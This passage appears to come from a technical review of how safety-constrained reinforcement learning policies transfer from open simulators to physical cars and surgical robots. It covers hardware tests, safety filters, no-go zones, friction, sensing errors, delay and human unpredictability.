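*Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning* (2024) comes closest to linking an open safety suite with a physical car. Its method constrains a policy with control barrier functions as it learns, and corrects a simple model of the robot's motion for effects such as skidding. The researchers compared the method with others on Safety Gym tasks, then tested it on an F1TENTH car, a small remote-controlled racing car.

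The barrier functions had to keep the car away from four walls and a round hazard with a radius of 0.8 metres in the middle of the course. The policy had been trained in simulation without collision avoidance, so it first had to avoid the walls and hazard on the physical car. This tests safety during training, which most simulation studies can ignore. In a comparison of travel times and safety violations, the methods averaged between 2.07 and 146.1 violations, so none avoided them completely. The constraints had the same form as in Safety Gym, but the course was new. The test is therefore evidence that the method transfers, but it does not show whether a policy trained under Safety Gym's cost would.

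*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) tested a learned safety filter instead of a learned driver. A network estimates from a top-down image whether the car can still avoid the edge of the track, and the filter corrects the steering and speed if necessary. The driver was MPPI, a planner that samples many possible sequences of commands, which the researchers deliberately tuned badly. Without the filter, it crashed in 56% of runs in one test and 48% in another, both simulated races at up to 10 metres per second.

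The researchers then adapted the networks to 20 smaller simulated tracks and ran the system on a Rosmaster R2 model car, on a track not used in training. Computing and sending each command over WiFi took about 50 milliseconds. The simulated car took acceleration and steering rate as commands, while the real car took forward and turning speeds. To prepare for such differences, the training included a simulated opponent that disturbed the car's motion. The researchers report that the filter coped with the delay and the mismatch, but this is evidence only about the filter, since MPPI is not a reinforcement learning policy.

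An earlier paper, *Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning with Time-Varying State and Control Constraints* (2021), tested its method on a small vehicle that steers by turning its two wheels at different speeds. The vehicle had to follow a path at 0.7 metres per second and pass a slower or equally fast vehicle on the same path without touching it. The researchers had no model of the forces on the vehicle, so they trained the policy offline on a geometric model of its motion, then ran it on the real vehicle unchanged. Leaving out the forces makes little difference at walking pace, but it would matter much more at road speeds.

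### A full-size van trained in CARLA

In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) moved policies from CARLA to a full-size electric Ford van in Madison, Wisconsin, with no training on real roads. They compared two policies, both trained with rewards from models that relate images to text. VLM-RL's reward compares each camera image with fixed descriptions of good and bad driving. DriveVLM-RL's reward also reacts to particular hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. Neither policy had a cost limit, and the image-and-text models were not used to drive the van.

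In CARLA, the policies receive an exact top-down map of the surroundings, but the van has to build its own from one front camera. A network labels each part of the image as road, vehicle and so on, and a geometric formula projects the labels onto the ground. The policy then chooses a curvature and a speed, which other software converts into steering and throttle commands for this van. Calibrating the van took about 30 minutes.

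A separate safety layer capped the speed at 15 km/h and limited how quickly the steering could change. It checked for nearby obstacles and drifting out of the lane. A trained safety driver could take over at any time. Each policy had 20 trials per scenario.

| Scenario | Completed by DriveVLM-RL | Completed by VLM-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Following another car | 18 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Passing a parked car and traffic cones | 16 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
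| Stop sign, in some cases with a pedestrian | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver intervened in 4 trials with DriveVLM-RL and 16 with VLM-RL. The driver intervened to prevent a collision or a traffic violation, so the counts measure safety, but they don't test performance against a limit set in simulation. With only 20 trials, 4 interventions are consistent with a true rate between about 6% and 44%, and even 6% would be far too high for unsupervised driving.

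Completion rates were much higher in the real-world test than in CARLA, but only because the real scenarios were easier. With the same kind of reconstructed map, DriveVLM-RL completed 8 of 30 simulated routes, collided on 9 and ran a red light on 13. It completed at most 10% of routes in four CARLA towns it had not trained in. Huang and colleagues point out that the real scenarios were slow and isolated, on road shapes already covered in the policy's training. They describe the test as a proof of concept with one vehicle at one site on one day. The results count as test-track evidence, even though the van drove on streets.

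Another of their tests suggests that the speed cap may have contributed a lot to safety. They replayed recorded camera images through DriveVLM-RL without moving the van. On the stop-sign recording, the policy set a target speed of 32.4 km/h with no hazard present and 30.0 km/h with one. A policy that sets a target of 30 km/h with a pedestrian ahead depends heavily on a layer that limits speed to 15 km/h. However, replayed images only approximate real driving because they don't change when the policy brakes. Huang and colleagues also did not report trials without the layer, so its actual contribution is unknown.

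### Other full-size cars and ordinary traffic

*Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation* (2021) describes PPO policies that learned to overtake in a simulator built from recorded driving, then drove a full-size Lexus. The recorded driving was at about 30 km/h, and the researchers halved that speed for the real tests. They measured how often the car needed intervention and how close it came to the other vehicle.

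The closest distance is a suitable quantity for testing a constraint because it means the same in simulation and on the road. The intervention rate means different things in the two settings, because the simulator counts an intervention when two vehicles overlap, whereas a human driver takes over before they touch. A policy that always passes with 10 centimetres to spare would have an intervention rate of zero in simulation and perhaps 100% on the road.

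Reinforcement learning has also controlled cars in ordinary traffic. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) reports that researchers ran such controllers on 100 vehicles on Interstate 24 in Nashville in November 2022 to smooth stop-and-go waves, and calls this the largest field test of automated vehicles for that purpose. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a controller of this type, trained on recorded highway driving. A failsafe threshold overrides it when necessary, and its developers add another safety layer when it runs on real cars. The tests therefore did not show whether the learned controller would keep a safe distance without these safeguards.

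Waymo has published reinforcement learning experiments in Waymax, but they do not show how much of the software in its driverless taxis was trained that way. The taxis' driving record comes from private software, sensors and safety checks working together, so it does not validate policies trained in the open environments.

### Surgical policies on the da Vinci Research Kit

Papers on four open surgical simulators, dVRL, UnityFlexML, SurRoL and ORBIT-Surgical, report running policies on a physical dVRK. *ORBIT-Surgical* (2024) reports a needle-lifting test.

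| Simulator | Physical task | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| dVRL | Bring the instrument or a held object within 3 mm of a goal | 10 goals | 10 |
| UnityFlexML | Grasp and lift silicone fat from an artificial kidney | 25 | 9 |
| SurRoL | Pick up a needle | 50 | 43 |
| SurRoL | Retrieve gauze | 25 | 24 |
| SurRoL | Centre the camera on a target | 10 | 9 |
| ORBIT-Surgical | Lift a needle | 20 | 10 |

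The papers report no measured forces or counts of forbidden contact for any of these tests. The tests provide evidence, of varying strength, that skills transfer beyond simulation.

Richter and colleagues made the picking test easier by treating the object, a small sponge, as attached to the gripper whenever the jaws closed. They also built a mock abdomen from pig liver, sausage and pork rind set in gelatine, with cavities full of coloured water. One arm sucked up the water to reveal metal pins, and the other picked up the pins and handed them to an assistant. A surgeon controlled the second arm in one version, and learned policies controlled it in another. The policies reached every goal, but the researchers had set the goals beforehand by moving the arms there by hand. The task did not involve cutting or pulling the pig tissue, which formed the cavity walls, so the result is closer to a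 phantom test than to a test on animal tissue.

Of the four teams, Tagliabue and colleagues tested the most difficult contact, because their arm had to grasp soft material. It touched the silicone fat from all 25 starting positions but held on to it from only 9, and in 2 other attempts it lost its grip while lifting. The researchers left out the fat near its rigid supports because the arm might have hit them. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the test did not show whether the policy would have avoided the supports. They also mention an earlier group that trained a tissue-handling policy with reinforcement learning and decided not to run it on a robot because its movements looked too hazardous.

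SurRoL's needle test has the best experimental design. Xu and colleagues trained policies under two grasping rules, friction and attachment, and ran the best policy from each on the robot. In simulation, the two policies had similar success rates under their own rules, 83.5% for friction and 82.0% for attachment. The robot trials used only starting positions from which both policies had succeeded in simulation. From those positions, the friction policy's success rate fell from 100% in simulation to 86% on the robot (43 of 50 attempts), while the attachment policy's fell to 58% (29 of 50). Policies with similar success rates in simulation can therefore perform very differently on a robot.

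*ORBIT-Surgical* attributes its policy's failures to the dVRK's cables, which stretch in a way the simulator does not model. To help the policy, the researchers measured the needle's starting position by hand and typed it in. They also put foam under the needle for safety. They ran two more tasks on the robot, passing a threaded needle through a ring and pushing one flexible tube into another, but in these the robot replayed movements from hand-written controllers instead of using a learned policy.

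### No-go zones on a physical robot

Hu and colleagues ran the only surgical hardware test here that compared a learned policy with and without a safety constraint. They used SSP, their barrier-function filter, with the DEX policy on a physical dVRK. The task was to pick up a needle or retrieve gauze, with a no-go zone between the robot and the object. The zone was either a sphere with a 40 mm radius or a cylinder with a 34 mm radius and a 30 mm length.

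Over 10 trials, the policy entered the zone every time without the filter and never with it. This is direct evidence that the constraint transferred, but the sample is small. The true violation rate with the filter could still be as high as 26% if the 10 trials covered all four combinations of task and zone, or 7% if each combination had 10 trials. The unfiltered result only confirms that the zone lay on the shortest path to the object. Hu and colleagues write that the filtered robot went around the zone and completed the grasp, but they give no success rate on hardware.

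The filter's model of the robot's motion was trained on data from SurRoL and ran on the dVRK unchanged. SurRoL treats the arm as a chain of rigid links, so the training data did not include cable stretch. The resulting errors matter less in a test with zones several centimetres wide than they would if a blood vessel were 3 mm from the cutting line.

In another test, the robot made a cutting motion on an artificial lung, with a filter meant to keep it out of a 90 mm radius sphere that represented blood vessels. The robot entered the sphere without the filter and went around it with the filter. A path follower chose the movements, so the test shows that the filter works on a phantom but not that it can restrain a reinforcement learning policy there. In a suturing test, a learned policy picked up the needle, and the path follower then drove it through a training board.

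The two formal-verification studies, on tissue retraction and colonoscopy, reported results from simulated anatomy. Their proofs apply to the trained network, so they would not cover errors that arise between the network's output and the movement of a real instrument.

### An incision constraint outside the learned policy

*An Open-Source Robotics Research Platform for Autonomous Laparoscopic Surgery* (Rodriguez, Mazza and colleagues, March 2026) describes a platform that uses general-purpose robot arms. Its controller must therefore hold the instrument's pivot point at the incision through software. The policy only chooses where the instrument's tip should go.

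Let r be the vector from the pivot point to the tip, and v the tip velocity that the policy or surgeon requests. The controller turns the instrument about the pivot at the rate

$$\omega=\frac{r\times v}{\lVert r\rVert^2},$$

and moves it in or out along its shaft for the part of v that points that way. It then calculates how the robot's hand, outside the body, has to move. Suppose the tip is 100 mm inside the pivot point and should move sideways at 10 mm/s. The instrument must turn at 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1 radians per second. If the hand is 300 mm outside the pivot point, it must move at 30 mm/s in the opposite direction. Whatever tip velocity the policy requests, the resulting command keeps the shaft passing through the pivot.

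The team tested the platform on a task in which the robot grasps the bowel and, together with an instrument controlled by a person, holds it taut. They recorded the distance between the pivot point and the instrument's shaft about 500 times per second.

| Setting | Median deviation |
|---|---|
| Phantom | 0.035 mm |
| Ex vivo tissue | 0.052 mm |
| Live pigs | 0.079 mm |

The largest deviations also stayed below 1 mm in every setting. This is the only test here that measured the same safety quantity on a phantom, on ex vivo tissue and in live animals. But the measurements come from the recorded demonstrations, in which a person controlled the robot. They show that the controller works, and it should also hold the pivot point for a learned policy because it treats a policy's commands the same way.

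Rodriguez and colleagues calculated the shaft's position from the robot's joint angles and compared it with the pivot point in the software, so they could not detect movement of the abdominal wall or bending of the shaft under load. If the animal's breathing lifted the wall by 5 mm, the shaft could pull on the incision while still passing exactly through the programmed point. The platform also has no force sensor yet, although the team plans to add one, so it cannot measure how hard the instrument presses on the abdominal wall or the bowel.

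The team also trained a policy on the recordings by imitation, and it succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts. They don't state whether they tested it on a phantom, on ex vivo tissue or in an animal. The platform can also run reinforcement learning policies through the same interface, though this policy did not come from an open simulator. An additional safety controller checks each action before the robot carries it out. The team calls the platform open-source, but when the paper appeared they had not yet released the code and planned to do so upon acceptance.

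Moving a constraint into the controller works well for the incision because the geometry is simple and the same in every operation. This would be harder for a rule such as "do not tear the bowel", which depends on tissue properties that the controller can't calculate from joint angles.

### Live animals and patients

*An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* tested a robot that held and moved the camera while surgeons removed kidneys from live pigs. The robot chose its movements using only the camera's video. The system was designed to learn from surgical expertise, so the experiment did not test a policy from an open simulator.

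Most robots that operate on patients have little autonomy. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review, cites a study of 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. On a scale from 0 (no autonomy) to 5 (full autonomy), 86% were at Level 1, where the robot assists a surgeon who stays in control. Only 6% reached Level 3, and none reached Level 4 or 5. The AquaBeam system, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet, is at Level 2. It carries out the surgeon's plan, so clearance of such a device is not evidence about policies that choose their own movements.

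### Friction, grip and tissue stiffness

A simulator with the wrong friction gives a policy the wrong idea of what its actions will do. A car's braking distance is roughly

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2\mu g},$$

where v is its speed, μ the friction between tyre and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 m/s². With a friction of 0.8, typical of a dry road, a car stops from 15 km/h in 1.1 metres. With 0.3, which is closer to packed snow, it needs 3 metres. From 50 km/h, the distances are 12 and 33 metres. A policy that learned to brake on a dry road would overshoot by about 2 metres in the first case and 20 in the second. Tests at 15 km/h, such as those with the van and the Lexus, therefore say little about whether a policy can cope with a slippery road at normal speed.

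For surgical robots, the main difficulty has been grasping tissue. UnityFlexML attaches the fat to the instrument once they are within 2 mm of each other. On the real robot, the arm's average positioning error was 1.7 mm, and the simulated fat was about 3 mm from its true position. If both errors were in the same direction, the jaws could close almost 5 mm off target. Tagliabue and colleagues note that a real grasp also depends on the tool's angle and the tissue's properties, which the simulated rule ignores.

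Wrong tissue stiffness is harder to detect because none of the learned policies above ran with a force sensor. Tagliabue and colleagues tuned their simulated fat to match the real silicone. They lifted the silicone at five points to three heights each and adjusted the simulation until its shape matched depth-camera recordings. But matching the shape does not guarantee the right force, as the appendix simulation showed, so a policy could lift a phantom successfully and still pull too hard on a kidney.

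### Errors in what the robot senses

Huang and colleagues measured how well their camera-based map matched CARLA's exact one. They used intersection over union, which is the area both maps mark divided by the area either one marks, so a perfect match scores 1. The road scored 0.35, and lane markings, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights all scored below 0.01.

The camera map marked 51% of the image as road, compared with 31% in the exact map, so it showed road where there was none. It also covered only about 20 metres ahead of the car. Training the policy further on these faulty maps made it more tolerant of their errors, but could not restore pedestrians missing from the maps. Huang and colleagues attribute both the collisions and the red-light violations in simulation to the poorer map.

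The problem remains even when simulated images are realistic. *ORBIT-Surgical* trained networks to find a needle in real photographs and scored them by the same measure. Training on 2,900 simulated images gave a score of 0.06, training on 100 real ones gave 0.15, and training on a mix of 1,000 simulated and 50 real images gave 0.42. The simulated images helped only in combination with real ones, and even the best network would give a policy a quite unreliable outline of the needle.

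A robot's estimate of its own position can also be wrong. A dVRK calculates the position of its instrument from sensors at its joints, so if a cable stretches, the tip may not be at the calculated position. Rodriguez and colleagues say they chose stiffer industrial arms because of this and other play in the mechanism. The error is a particular problem for no-go zones, because the robot could enter one without recording a violation.

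### Delay

Many simulators apply an action immediately, but a real robot must first process its sensor data and send a command. During a delay τ, a vehicle moving at speed v travels a distance vτ while acting on old sensor data. At 10 m/s, the top speed in the simulated races, a vehicle with the model car's 50-millisecond delay would travel half a metre in that time.

The van needed 26.8 milliseconds to process each image and choose an action, not counting the time to capture the image and send the command. At 15 km/h it moved 11 centimetres in that time. Huang and colleagues also timed a large image-and-text model that would choose actions directly. It took 580 milliseconds per decision, enough for the van to travel 2.4 metres at the same speed.

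A safety filter can allow for a known delay by acting earlier. Keeping movements small, as dVRL does with its 1 mm limit, reduces the effect of delay and of unmodelled forces. It also slows the robot, and a surgeon may not want to wait.

### People who behave unlike the simulation

Simulated drivers follow a few rules, and a policy can learn to exploit those rules. Some of the Waymax policies seem to have done this by relying on other cars to brake. On a road, the same behavior might lead a car to pull out in front of a driver who is looking at a phone. The van trials were unlikely to reveal this problem because they involved one car to follow, a parked car and a pedestrian at a crossing, but no driver who cut in or refused to yield.

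Surgical robots have to work with people too. In the bowel task, a human assistant holds the other side of the tissue and can change its tension by pulling earlier or harder than expected. A tired surgeon, or one who changes plan halfway through a movement, would behave differently from the simulated partners in the haptic shared-control study.

Researchers can make policies less dependent on exact behaviour by adding disturbances during training. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* summarises a test with scaled vehicles at a roundabout, where a policy trained with random noise in its observations and actions cut travel time by 5% compared with one trained without noise. A later study got better results by training a policy against an opponent that chose the disturbances. Random noise is still a poor substitute for a person, because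 it may make a simulated driver brake a little late but will not make one wave another car through and then go anyway.
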